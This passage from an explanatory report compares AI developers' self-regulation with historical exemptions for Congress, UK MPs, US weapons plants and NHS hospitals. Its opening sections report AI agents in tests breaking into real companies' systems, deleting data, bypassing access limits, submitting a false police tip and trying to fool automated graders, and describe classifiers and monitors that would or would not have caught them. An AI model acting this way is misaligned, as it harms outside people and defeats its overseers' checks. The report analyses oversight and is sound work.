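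Anthropic's September assessment describes four incidents. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find this incident until August because its first search had missed the relevant records.

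In July Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Its first account relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Anthropic also found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers that stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off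 from the internet as planned.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta blaming a configuration error by Irregular, an outside firm that runs cybersecurity tests for it. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, not a model breaking out. Meta gave few other details. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, asking, among other things, how the company authorises weaker guardrails during testing.

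The same problem can arise when an outside organisation tests a model. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the release safeguards were off. A rule that covered only developers' internal use would not have applied to these tests.

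### The false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a larger group of milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

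One of the forms was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages, including this one, and carry them out. The model had been told not to submit anything destructive, but it invented an eyewitness account and submitted it (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and took another nine days to tell the police. The police had not noticed it because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

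*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Haiku 4.5 was a publicly available model, and not an unusually powerful one. Anthropic had introduced it in October 2025 as part of its small, fast class of models, and was selling it to customers when the model wrote the tip nine months later. Anthropic had already gone through whatever rules applied to its release. The harm came from giving the model a loosely defined job on live websites and not checking promptly what it had done.

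### Ordinary internal work

The break-ins and the false tip all happened in tests. Less is publicly known about how models behave in ordinary work. Anthropic's October disclosure includes some behaviour from internal use, and Mythos Preview's most worrying conduct appeared when staff used it, after the 24-hour review had found nothing alarming. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview was a failure to control people rather than the model.

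An incident at Meta is a clearer example. Bonifield (2026), in *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, reported that an internal AI agent gave an employee inaccurate technical advice, and that staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours as a result. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. A filter on dangerous requests would probably not have helped, because requests for technical advice are ordinary. Any released model can also give bad advice, but here the advice affected systems that held Meta's user data. Tighter staff permissions and a second check on changes would address that risk more directly.

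### Would release rules have prevented the incidents?

Applying every release safeguard to every internal use would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three main incidents, but it would also have made the tests impossible to run. Anthropic has since built a safeguard better suited to testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This lets a model attack the practice target freely while preventing it from attacking anyone else. The same rule would make little sense for released products, whose users often want an agent to go online.

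A requirement to test models before use would have done less, because most of these incidents happened during such testing. Anthropic's usual checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. The company has since added a simulated version of the faulty test. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Running that simulation before giving a model to outside testers could help, but only against similar failures.

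The waiting periods that Amodei and annawang propose would not have stopped the July tests, since neither covers safety testing. A ban on all use of unreleased models would have stopped OpenAI's research model only if it also covered testing. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol would have remained available, and an agent running on that model separately ran code on a Hugging Face server.

Disclosure rules would have had a weaker effect. California's public reporting duty does not apply to a research model that never leaves the company. If it had covered internal use, OpenAI would have had to tell the public that the model existed and what its risk assessments had found. The report might have attracted useful questions, but it could not have described the message board if OpenAI's own security leaders did not understand it.

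### Why the incidents do not give a rate

Released models also cause harm. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers attackers who misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Those attackers intended harm, whereas in the July tests the agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. The published figures can't show whether internal or public use causes more damage for the same amount of use.

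The figures depend heavily on what a company counts. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million internal records and found four serious incidents, spread over seven test runs. That rate is tiny partly because many of the records came from work with little opportunity to cause harm. The UK institute saw unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, all of which were hacking exercises with internet access. Neither figure describes typical internal use, and a fair comparison with public use would require the same search of customers' sessions.

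Companies also choose when to look for incidents and how much to disclose. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's announcement, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as "very brief and vague". California's mandatory reports may not provide the missing information. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not be a reportable loss of control under SB 53. It might not qualify as deception of the developer either, because OpenAI found that its agents had mostly tried to fool automated graders and saw little sign that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. The company could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report. The false murder tip also appears to fall outside the law's definition.

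## How were Congress and the House of Commons brought under rules they made for others?

For more than half a century, the United States Congress exempted itself from workplace laws it passed for private employers. It ended most of these exemptions in 1995. The British House of Commons included itself in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but resisted when journalists used the Act to request its members' expense claims. A newspaper published the claims in 2009.

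### How Congress exempted itself

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required many employers to pay a minimum wage, but Congress left its own workers out. According to Roll Call's *Living under the laws they make*, it did the same in later laws. The exemptions affected politicians' aides, the Capitol's cleaners and police officers, and researchers at the Library of Congress. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers from discriminating by race, religion or sex but exempted Congress. Greenberg (1993) recounts in *Should Congress Be Above the Law?* that it emerged in the mid-1970s that an official placement office for congressional jobs routinely accepted discriminatory requests from congressmen. Greenberg wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wanted the exemptions to end.

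Few of these laws exempted Congress by name. Drafters usually left it off the list of bodies covered, or defined a key word to exclude it. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 applied to every "employer", but its definition of the word excluded the United States.

Members who defended the exemptions appealed to the separation of powers between Congress, the president and the courts. Executive agencies enforce most workplace laws, so a president could in theory send inspectors to harass opponents in Congress. Defenders also cited the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which stops anyone outside Congress from holding members legally liable for what they say and do as legislators.

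The danger was real, but it did not justify such wide exemptions. As Greenberg pointed out, members already had to obey tax and criminal law, two of the areas most open to political abuse. The Labor Department, an executive agency, already decided compensation claims by injured congressional staff. A federal appeals court had also recognized a much narrower exemption. It let the manager of a House restaurant sue for sex discrimination, but barred a race discrimination suit by a clerk who transcribed testimony, because the clerk's duties were closely tied to lawmaking. On that reasoning, the Constitution did not entitle Congress to deny its cleaners the minimum wage.

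Congress created some internal substitutes. In 1988 the House adopted its own ban on discrimination and set up an office to hear complaints. Members and congressional staff sat on the panels that decided cases, and employees could not appeal to a court. Over four years the office received more than 1,200 enquiries, but employees filed only 16 cases. Four went through the whole process, and one ended in the employee's favour.

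None of the 16 cases involved sexual harassment. But in a 1993 *Washington Post* survey of congressional employees, 93% said they would be reluctant to file a harassment claim against a member, and the reported rate of harassment was similar to that in private companies. The shortage of complaints was therefore weak evidence of how members behaved.

### What changed by January 1995

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, sponsored the Senate bill to end the exemptions. He told Roll Call that constituents kept asking why Congress did not have to live under the same laws as they did. He thought most opponents, whatever their constitutional arguments, simply did not want to be bothered by the rules.

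Grassley also hoped that members would repeal burdensome laws once they had to follow them. This suited employers, who by Greenberg's account were spending more than half a trillion dollars a year to comply with federal rules. Civil-rights advocates and union leaders had a different reason to support the bill, since it would protect congressional workers. They and business lobbyists all welcomed its passage.

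In 1992 John Boehner, a Republican congressman from Ohio, invited a federal safety team to inspect his office. The team found hazards, including ragged carpets, that could have cost a private employer $1,500 in fines. Boehner and other members then asked for a wider audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The auditors found 140 safety violations in House offices and those of the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the buildings, for which a private employer would have faced almost $1 million in fines.

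By 1993, more than half of the House had signed on to a bill to bring Congress under the rules it made for others, and 87% of respondents in one poll supported the principle. Grassley had won partial coverage of the Senate in two earlier laws, but the general proposal had never received a yes-or-no vote in either chamber. The Speaker had appointed a task force to revise the bill, and its sponsors agreed to work with it.

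The 1994 elections ended the deadlock. Republicans made the measure the first promise in their manifesto, the Contract with America, and won control of both chambers. The House passed its first version on 4 January 1995, the opening day of the new Congress. Opposition that had held up the bill for years almost disappeared when members had to vote on it in public. The final bill passed the Senate 98 to 1 and the House 390 to 0, and President Clinton signed it on 23 January.

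### The Congressional Accountability Act

The *Congressional Accountability Act of 1995*, as amended, applies twelve federal laws to the legislative branch, including the 1938 wage law, the job discrimination provisions of the Civil Rights Act and the 1970 workplace safety law. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, which enforces the Act, says it protects more than 30,000 employees.

The Act also makes it harder for Congress to exempt itself by omission. When a committee reports a bill on employment conditions, it must explain how the bill applies to the legislative branch, or why it does not. If the explanation is missing, any member can object to the chamber considering the bill, though a majority can vote to waive the requirement. The enforcement office's board must also review federal employment law every two years and recommend which further provisions should cover Congress.

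In setting up enforcement, Congress partly accommodated its defenders' constitutional objection. Most other workers must first take a discrimination claim to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (an executive agency) or a state equivalent. Congress instead created a separate body within the legislative branch, originally called the Office of Compliance.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act's Employment Discrimination Provisions* (2026) describes the current procedure. An employee has 180 days after a violation to file a claim with the office. A hearing officer first reviews the claim. If it is viable, the employee can request a confidential hearing before a second officer, who can award damages. Either side can appeal to the office's board and then to a federal appeals court. The employee can instead sue in a federal district court within 70 days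 of filing the claim.

The right to go to court is probably the most important part of this arrangement, because House employees lacked it under the 1988 system. Greenberg had warned that any coverage would be almost completely ineffective if Congress kept enforcement to itself. Under the Act, Congress still runs the first stage, but employees can then take the case to judges whom Congress cannot dismiss at will.

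### The 2018 reform

The separate office kept much of its work confidential. In 2018, during the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, Congress changed the system. Employees can now consult a confidential adviser about their rights and get help drafting a claim. The system now protects unpaid interns and fellows from discrimination and harassment. Offices must display a notice of workplace rights, and the enforcement office must survey staff about their working environment once in each two-year Congress. Mediation, which a 1993 draft of the Act would have made compulsory, now takes place only if both sides agree.

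The reform also lets the public see which members' offices have paid out through the taxpayer-funded account, and how much, according to Roll Call. Members must personally repay certain awards and settlements if they harassed an employee or retaliated against one for complaining. They do not have to repay the cost of other discrimination claims under the Act, but a House rule blocks the settlement of a claim against a member personally unless that member agrees to repay the Treasury. A bill now before Congress would write a broader duty to repay into law.

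### What changed at the Capitol, and what is still exempt

The clearest improvements are physical. Staff used to chain exterior doors of the Capitol shut at night, which could have trapped cleaners in a fire. After the cleaners complained, inspections by the new office prompted Congress to deal with this and other obstacles to evacuation. In 1998 the office issued citations over flammable liquids stored around the site, and the Architect of the Capitol began to clean up the storage.

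Changes in how members treat their staff are harder to establish. Employees across the legislative branch filed 59 claims in 2023, two of them against the offices of House members. The low figure could mean that members behave well or that staff are still afraid to complain. Kevin Mulshine, a senior adviser at the office when it opened, left after about two years because it waited for complaints instead of seeking out problems. He now calls it "a backwater agency", but Grassley thinks it has worked properly.

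Grassley hoped that Congress would cut burdensome laws, but Roll Call found that in the following 30 years Congress left federal labour laws mostly untouched and expanded protections where it did change them.

Some exemptions survived. The 1993 versions of the bill would have applied the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, to Congress, but the law that passed did not, and it still does not as amended. Greenberg had argued that applying the act would expose members who privately lobbied regulators for favoured constituents. In about 2012, when Congress was moving to apply insider-trading law explicitly to its members, Fox News reported that Congress was also exempt from subpoenas in safety investigations and from the duty to keep records of workplace injuries.

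Congress has been slow to close such gaps. The Office of Compliance recommended extensions of the Act in 1996, 1998, 2000 and 2002. A bill containing many of them expired at the end of 2004 without a vote. The House allowed its political staff to unionise only in 2022, and the Senate has not done so. In 2023 the enforcement office submitted regulations to protect employees who serve in the military, but Congress has not acted on them.

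### British MPs and the Freedom of Information Act

Congress is exempt from freedom of information law, but when Parliament passed the Freedom of Information Act in 2000, it listed the House of Commons among the public authorities that would have to answer requests from January 2005.

Members of Parliament (MPs) from outside London could claim an allowance for nights spent away from their main home on parliamentary business. The House made the rules, its officials checked the claims, and it published only each MP's yearly total. In 2002 the Speaker, who presides over the House, told MPs that, according to legal advice, these totals would meet the House's obligations under the Act.

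In 2005 and 2006 the journalists Jonathan Ungoed-Thomas, Ben Leapman and Heather Brooke asked for the details behind the totals for 14 MPs, including Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and David Cameron. The House refused, and the journalists complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act. The Commissioner ordered only a breakdown of the claims into twelve categories. The House appealed against that order, while the journalists asked for all the details.

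Some MPs meanwhile tried to change the law. The *Freedom of Information (Amendment) Bill* (2007), sponsored by the Conservative MP David Maclean, would have exempted both Houses of Parliament and MPs' letters to public authorities. There was a reasonable case for protecting the letters, which often contain constituents' private problems, but the bill also covered expenses. According to Press Gazette, these accounted for 167 of the 360 requests the Commons had received since 2005. The bill passed its first Commons debate unopposed on 19 January 2007, three days after a tribunal had ordered the House to release details of MPs' travel claims.

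In a debate recorded by Hansard (2007), one MP objected that the House had decided on freedom of information for almost everybody but was trying to exempt itself. On 18 May the Commons still passed the bill to exempt Parliament, but it never became law, and the exemption had been shelved by the autumn. The government instead dealt with the privacy problem by telling public bodies not to release MPs' constituency letters except in exceptional circumstances.

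### The High Court ruling and the last attempt at an exemption

The journalists won at the Information Tribunal in February 2008, and the House appealed to the High Court. According to the High Court's *Corporate Officer of the House of Commons v The Information Commissioner* (2008), the House's main arguments were that disclosure would be unfair to MPs who had followed the rules, distract them with press questions and discourage able people from standing for election. The House also argued that MPs who had supplied the most paperwork would face the most scrutiny. Officials made these arguments on MPs' behalf, and none of the MPs named in the case had personally objected to disclosure.

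The tribunal had found that unclear rules and very limited checks created a risk of misuse, and the High Court agreed that this strengthened the case for openness. There was already evidence that one MP had claimed for a property that did not exist. On 16 May 2008 the court dismissed the appeal, holding that once Parliament had passed a law that applied to itself, MPs could not reasonably expect to "exempt themselves" without openly amending or repealing it.

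Under parliamentary privilege, Parliament normally governs its own affairs without supervision by the courts. But Parliament had included the House in the Act, and the Speaker had not used his power to certify that disclosure would breach privilege. The judges could therefore enforce the Act without deciding what MPs ought to be able to claim.

In January 2009 the government proposed an order that would have changed the law to limit disclosure to an annual overall figure for each member, as the UK Parliament's *Committee concern over Freedom of Information* (2009) explains. Klaushofer (2009), in *Climb-down on MPs' expenses*, reported that the plan would have reversed the court's ruling and kept 1.2 million receipts from the public. The government planned to instruct its own MPs to vote for it. More than 7,000 people joined a Facebook group against the plan, and campaigners sent thousands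 of emails to MPs. On 21 January, the day before the vote, the government dropped the proposal after the Conservatives withdrew their support.

The receipts were still unpublished in May, when the *Daily Telegraph* began printing details from a leaked copy. Some MPs had allegedly switched which home they called their main one so they could claim more, a practice known as "flipping". MPs could also claim taxpayers' money towards the mortgage interest on a second home and keep any profit when they sold it.

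The Speaker resigned. An official review of five years of claims asked 390 MPs to repay about £1.3 million, which appeals reduced to £1.12 million. The Independent reported that the review cost £1.16 million. The National Audit Office (2011), which audits public spending, recorded that four MPs had gone to prison. The House also lacked adequate evidence for £13.9 million of expenses.

### The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority

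The government introduced legislation for an independent regulator in June 2009, and Parliament passed it before the summer break. Jack Straw, the minister who introduced the bill, admitted to "a collective failure by this place effectively to regulate itself" (quoted in Kelly, *Parliamentary Standards*, 2020).

The new regulator, the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), began paying expenses in May 2010. Parliament also gave it control of MPs' pay and pensions that year. IPSA writes the expenses rules, checks claims and publishes each MP's spending every two months. A separate Compliance Officer investigates complaints and can fine MPs or make them repay money. MPs no longer write the rules or approve claims, but they still have some part in the process because the Speaker appoints IPSA's chair through a parliamentary committee.

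In *MPs' expenses and allowances* (2009), the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent advisory body, welcomed the new regulator but criticised how hastily Parliament had created it. The committee thought the old system would probably not have survived so long if the public had been able to see every claim. It also noted that auditors had previously accepted an MP's signed statement that a claim followed the rules, without checking further.

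The committee wanted outside control over money but advised against giving IPSA responsibility for the code that governs MPs' wider conduct. An external code could conflict with parliamentary privilege, and only the House could punish members who broke it. The House kept responsibility for the code but later added outsiders to the committee that oversees it. By 2020 that committee had seven lay members with full voting rights and seven MPs.

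### Did MPs' conduct change?

The changes in the expenses rules are better evidence of reform than MPs' compliance rate, which was 99.9% in 2024 according to a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. High compliance alone does not prove much, because many of the claims that angered the public in 2009 were within the old rules. IPSA pays for rent or hotels but not mortgages, so MPs can no longer build up a private asset at public expense. It also bars MPs from using its funding to employ family members.

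Misuse still occurs. In the Hansard Society's *Who really sets MPs' pay* (2026), IPSA's chair Richard Lloyd said there are about 30 investigations a year, a minority of which uphold the complaint. Most problems are minor, but one former MP received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. The Irish Times' *DUP MP Gregory Campbell faces inquiry by UK expenses watchdog* (August 2026) reported a new investigation into a serving MP's office costs.

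The National Audit Office found in 2011 that the new system safeguarded public money but took too little account of its effects on MPs' work. Most MPs told the auditors that they were claiming less than they were entitled to and covering legitimate costs themselves. IPSA has since simplified its procedures, and the share of MPs and their staff who rate it as good or very good has risen from about 25% in 2019 to 66%.

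## What ended the exemptions of state-run weapons plants and hospitals?

The American government's nuclear weapons plants and the hospitals of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were exempt from rules that private businesses had to obey. Court rulings, a criminal investigation and new laws brought the plants' chemical waste under outside control between 1984 and 1992, but the Department of Energy, which owns the plants, still regulates their nuclear safety itself. The hospitals lost their exemption in two steps, in 1987 and 1991, after an outbreak of food poisoning that caused or contributed to the deaths of 19 patients.

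### How the weapons plants came to regulate themselves

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the country's nuclear weapons programme, and it also set the safety rules for its own plants. In 1954 Congress gave the Commission two more jobs, promoting civilian nuclear power and licensing private companies' reactors. Critics came to see these as incompatible, since a strict licensing decision could hold back the industry the agency was also promoting.

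The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission. A new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing commercial reactors, and the weapons plants went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress had dealt with the conflict of interest for power companies but not for the government's own plants, where the people responsible for producing warheads still decided how safely to produce them. Private contractors ran most of these plants day to day, but neither the NRC nor the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety at private companies, generally had authority over them.

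The usual justification was national defence. In a discussion published in Environmental Law Reporter (1992), Mark Schroeder of the Department said that defence had always been an exclusively federal matter, which typically left the states no room to intervene, and that Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act in that context. The Act also restricted information about weapons and nuclear materials. An ordinary inspector could not see much of what went on in a weapons plant, and a public report on its waste might reveal something about what it made.

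### The Y-12 case and the argument from secrecy

The Department began to lose its exemption in a dispute over chemical waste. In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which regulates hazardous waste and expressly covers federal sites. The law exempted activities and substances covered by the Atomic Energy Act, but only where the two laws were inconsistent. The Department read this as exempting its weapons plants entirely. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the waste law, disagreed, and in February 1984 the Justice Department (1984) wrote a legal opinion on the question.

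By then the question was also in court. Y-12, a complex of about 260 buildings in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made components for nuclear weapons. Its waste contained mercury, cadmium and other pollutants, some of which leaked into groundwater and nearby streams. In May 1983 the Department of Energy admitted that the plant had lost about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups sued, and the State of Tennessee joined the suit.

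The Department argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred states from regulating its activities and gave the Department the power to set standards for its plants. It also argued that the waste law would force it to disclose secret weapons data. In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984), Judge Robert Taylor of the federal district court in eastern Tennessee rejected these arguments. Y-12 already had to follow state and local rules under several other environmental laws, so the Department could hardly claim that such rules were incompatible with its work, and its power to set standards was not exclusive.

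Taylor accepted that the Department would not have to obey the waste law to the extent that doing so meant disclosing restricted nuclear data. But the Department had to prove that obeying the law would have this effect, and it had only asserted it. Taylor said he could not assume it, just as he could not assume that the law would make private companies reveal their trade secrets. Congress had also let the president exempt a federal site from the waste law, but the Department had apparently never asked for such an exemption. After the ruling, the Department needed either evidence that a rule threatened secrecy or a president willing to take responsibility for setting the rule aside.

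The same case also dealt with water pollution. Since 1974 the Department had held a permit for discharges at four points around Y-12. It argued that this permit covered every other discharge from the site, including those from more than 200 pipes that emptied into a creek. Taylor disagreed and ordered the Department to apply for the missing permits "with all deliberate speed". He imposed no fine, partly because the Department had already agreed to reduce the damage and partly because the plant was essential to the country's nuclear defence, which few private polluters could have claimed.

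Radioactive material stayed outside the waste law. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, in *Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities Now Subject to RCRA*, reported that under a 1987 federal rule the EPA and the states would control hazardous chemicals at the Department of Energy's sites, while the NRC or the Department itself would regulate the radioactive part of the same waste. The Department was slow to comply. In August 1991 a court in Colorado found that it was illegally storing this mixed waste without a permit at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991).

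### An advisory board and a raid

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew attention to the Department of Energy's own ageing reactors, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Department on nuclear safety. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can inspect weapons plants, hold hearings and demand documents. It sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly accept or reject each one. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to health or safety, it also sends its recommendation to the president. But it cannot fine the Department, license a plant or close one.

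The board partly answered the objection about secrecy, because its members and staff could hold security clearances and read documents closed to the public. But the Secretary, who was also responsible for producing the weapons, still made the final decision.

Criminal law gave outsiders more power, though only over the Department of Energy's contractors, which the Department's legal immunity did not protect. On 6 June 1989, the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, where Rockwell International made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any individual or the Department, although the Department owned Rocky Flats and was supposed to supervise the work there.

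### Who could fine the Department?

In 1986 Ohio sued the Department of Energy, seeking penalties for operating Fernald, a uranium processing plant, without the required hazardous waste permit. The two sides settled almost everything, including how much the Department would pay if the courts held it liable for its past violations. The Department accepted that it needed permits, and that a court could fine it until it obeyed an order to comply. But it denied that a state could fine it for violations it had already committed. It relied on sovereign immunity, the principle that the government can be sued or penalised only if it has consented.

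The Supreme Court sided with the Department in April 1992. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice David Souter wrote that Congress can give up federal immunity only by saying so unequivocally, and that neither the waste law nor the Clean Water Act did so for fines that punish past conduct. Ohio had argued that federal plants would never comply without the threat of such fines. Souter conceded that an agency might break the law in cases where that threat would have made it comply. But he thought fines for defying a court order could be just as costly, so an agency would be foolish to plan on ignoring the law indefinitely.

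That is a good answer for an agency already under a court order. Before then, the agency has less reason to obey the law, because it can pollute for years and owe nothing as long as it stops when a judge tells it to.

Congress reversed half of the decision within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 made federal agencies liable for fines under the hazardous waste law, including fines for past conduct, much as private companies were. The Department got a three-year delay before it could be fined for storing mixed waste, much of which it had no way to treat, and it had to draw up treatment plans. The Act did not amend the Clean Water Act, so the Supreme Court's ruling still applied to water pollution.

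### Why the Department kept control of safety

None of these changes gave an outside regulator power over nuclear or worker safety, which the Department still regulates at most of its sites. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had criticised this arrangement for years. GAO's 1998 *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* noted that the Department relied on its own staff to make sure its facilities were safe.

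The Department's leaders had already committed in 1993 to outside regulation of worker safety. In 1996 they endorsed a plan to phase out self-regulation over ten years, starting with legislation by 1998. Instead, in late 1997, Secretary Federico Peña began a two-year pilot in which the NRC and OSHA simulated regulating selected sites. The following August, the Department of Energy (1998) was still telling the safety board that outside regulation would bring "clear benefits" if the Department planned the transition carefully.

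The NRC and OSHA concluded from the pilot that they could regulate the Department's science laboratories. But Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, decided not to go ahead, citing the cost and other uncertainties. GAO's *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1999) describes a dispute between the Department and the NRC over the cost and added value of outside regulation.

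Later evidence favoured the NRC's side, at least for the laboratories. In 2002, GAO's *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* reported that the laboratories would not need prohibitively expensive upgrades to qualify for a licence. By then the plan had lapsed. Because Congress had not passed the legislation, it was left to the Department to decide whether to give up its own authority, and each new Secretary could reconsider the question.

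The Department of Energy can fine its contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules, but in the 1990s a legal exemption for some nonprofit contractors excused about $600,000 of the $1.8 million in penalties it had assessed. The Department wanted to keep the exemption and expand it. GAO's *Department of Energy Should Strengthen Its Enforcement Program* recommended that Congress consider abolishing it, pointing out that other regulators collect penalties from nonprofit organisations.

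### Crown immunity in British hospitals

In Britain, an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, meaning the state, unless the Act says so or clearly implies it. NHS health authorities shared this immunity, so food hygiene law did not apply to hospital kitchens. An NHS hospital could not be prosecuted for a filthy kitchen, as a café or private hospital could.

Governments told health authorities to act as if the law did apply. According to Hansard, a 1977 circular instructed them to give environmental health officers, who work as inspectors for local councils, "open access" to their kitchens, and not to use their immunity as an excuse for poor standards. The inspectors could look at whatever they liked and recommend improvements, but they had no legal right to enter and could not take a hospital to court if it ignored them.

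The inspectors' professional body surveyed 1,627 hospitals in 1976 and 1977. It found food-handling areas below the legal standard in 60% of them, and judged that 8% would have faced prosecution but for their immunity. When inspectors went back to the worst kitchens in 1978, 45 hospitals were still bad enough to prosecute. In 1985, 60% of kitchens were again breaking the rules, according to figures quoted in Hansard (1986), and inspectors would have prosecuted 97 hospitals, about a tenth of those they surveyed.

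These figures came from people campaigning for the power to prosecute. Their professional body could not give the government the names of the 97 hospitals, so ministers could not check its judgement. The two surveys may also have covered different hospitals. Even so, if eight years of open access and free advice had worked well, the second survey should have found some improvement.

### The outbreak at Stanley Royd

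An outbreak of salmonella began on 26 August 1984 at Stanley Royd, a psychiatric hospital in Wakefield, in the north of England. Many of its patients were elderly, and its buildings dated from 1818. Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for the NHS, told the House of Commons that food poisoning had made 355 patients and 106 staff ill and had caused or contributed to 19 deaths (Hansard, 1986). He had announced a public inquiry within weeks of the outbreak, following an investigation by *The Sunday Times*. *Food poison deaths probe may reveal NHS flaws* (Deer, 1985) described it as the first public inquiry into the running of a hospital.

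The inquiry concluded that contaminated chickens had probably brought the bacteria into the kitchen. The infection most likely spread through cold roast beef, which staff had not refrigerated properly. Staff knew the rules of good catering but ignored them, supervisors failed to supervise, and managers failed to check. Once patients fell ill, medical and nursing managers neither sought help from outside specialists nor accepted it when it was offered.

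The hospital had received earlier warnings. Michael Meacher, speaking for the opposition, told the Commons that Stanley Royd had had salmonella outbreaks in 1974 and 1979, and that a district medical officer had called its kitchens "a culinary disaster area" seven years before the deaths. Fowler accepted that the hospital should have had a new kitchen long before. The money was available, but the regional health authority had not acted. Fowler insisted that the building was not to blame. *In the shadow of the asylum*, a later historical article, gives the building more of the blame, because its Victorian structure made it harder to clean, to keep food cold and to carry meals to patients.

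The inquiry's finding on Crown immunity disappointed reformers. The environmental health officers who gave evidence all said they would not have prosecuted Stanley Royd over its kitchen even if they had been able to. The inquiry therefore found it "impossible to recommend any change in the law". It suggested instead that inspectors serve a "Crown notice" on a health authority that broke the rules. Like a recommendation from the American safety board, the notice would have recorded the criticism but carried no penalty.

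The officers' evidence is a strong reason to doubt that a prosecution would have prevented the outbreak. It is weaker evidence that the threat of prosecution would have made no difference, since that threat might have made managers less willing to delay replacing the kitchen year after year. Geoffrey Lofthouse, an MP whose brother-in-law died in the outbreak, told the Commons that lifting the immunity would at least have been an added safeguard.

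### Parliament removes the immunity

The government had for some time resisted ending the immunity. In October 1985 one of its ministers argued in the House of Lords that a prosecution comes only after the event, whereas the government wanted to prevent outbreaks (Hansard, 1985). But few others defended the immunity. Inspectors, trade unions, nurses and doctors all campaigned against it, and Lord Ennals, once responsible for the NHS, said that even the health authorities' own association would welcome its end.

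On 6 February 1986, about two weeks after the inquiry's report came out, the government went further than the inquiry had advised. According to Hansard, it announced that recent events called for stronger safeguards and that it would make hospital kitchens subject to food hygiene law. The first version of the bill covered only food hygiene, but the House of Lords added workplace health and safety law against the government's wishes. Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, had mocked the narrower version, saying a well-informed cockroach could escape the law by moving from the kitchen to the operating theatre.

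The National Health Service (Amendment) Act 1986, which took effect on 7 February 1987, gave inspectors a legal right to enter hospital kitchens and the power to prosecute. The *National Health Service and Community Care Act 1990* (1990) then ended Crown immunity for health service bodies, with some specific exemptions. Other parts of the state were unaffected. In the final debate on the 1986 Act, the MP Jack Ashley said that more than 10,000 government premises would still be immune, and he wanted to extend the change to prisons and military kitchens (Hansard, 1986). Prisons are still immune from health and safety law. In July 2025, an MP introduced a bill to remove that immunity, but Westminster Brief's *Crown Immunity (Prisons) Bill* (2025) lists no progress beyond the first reading.

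### Did hospitals improve once inspectors could prosecute?

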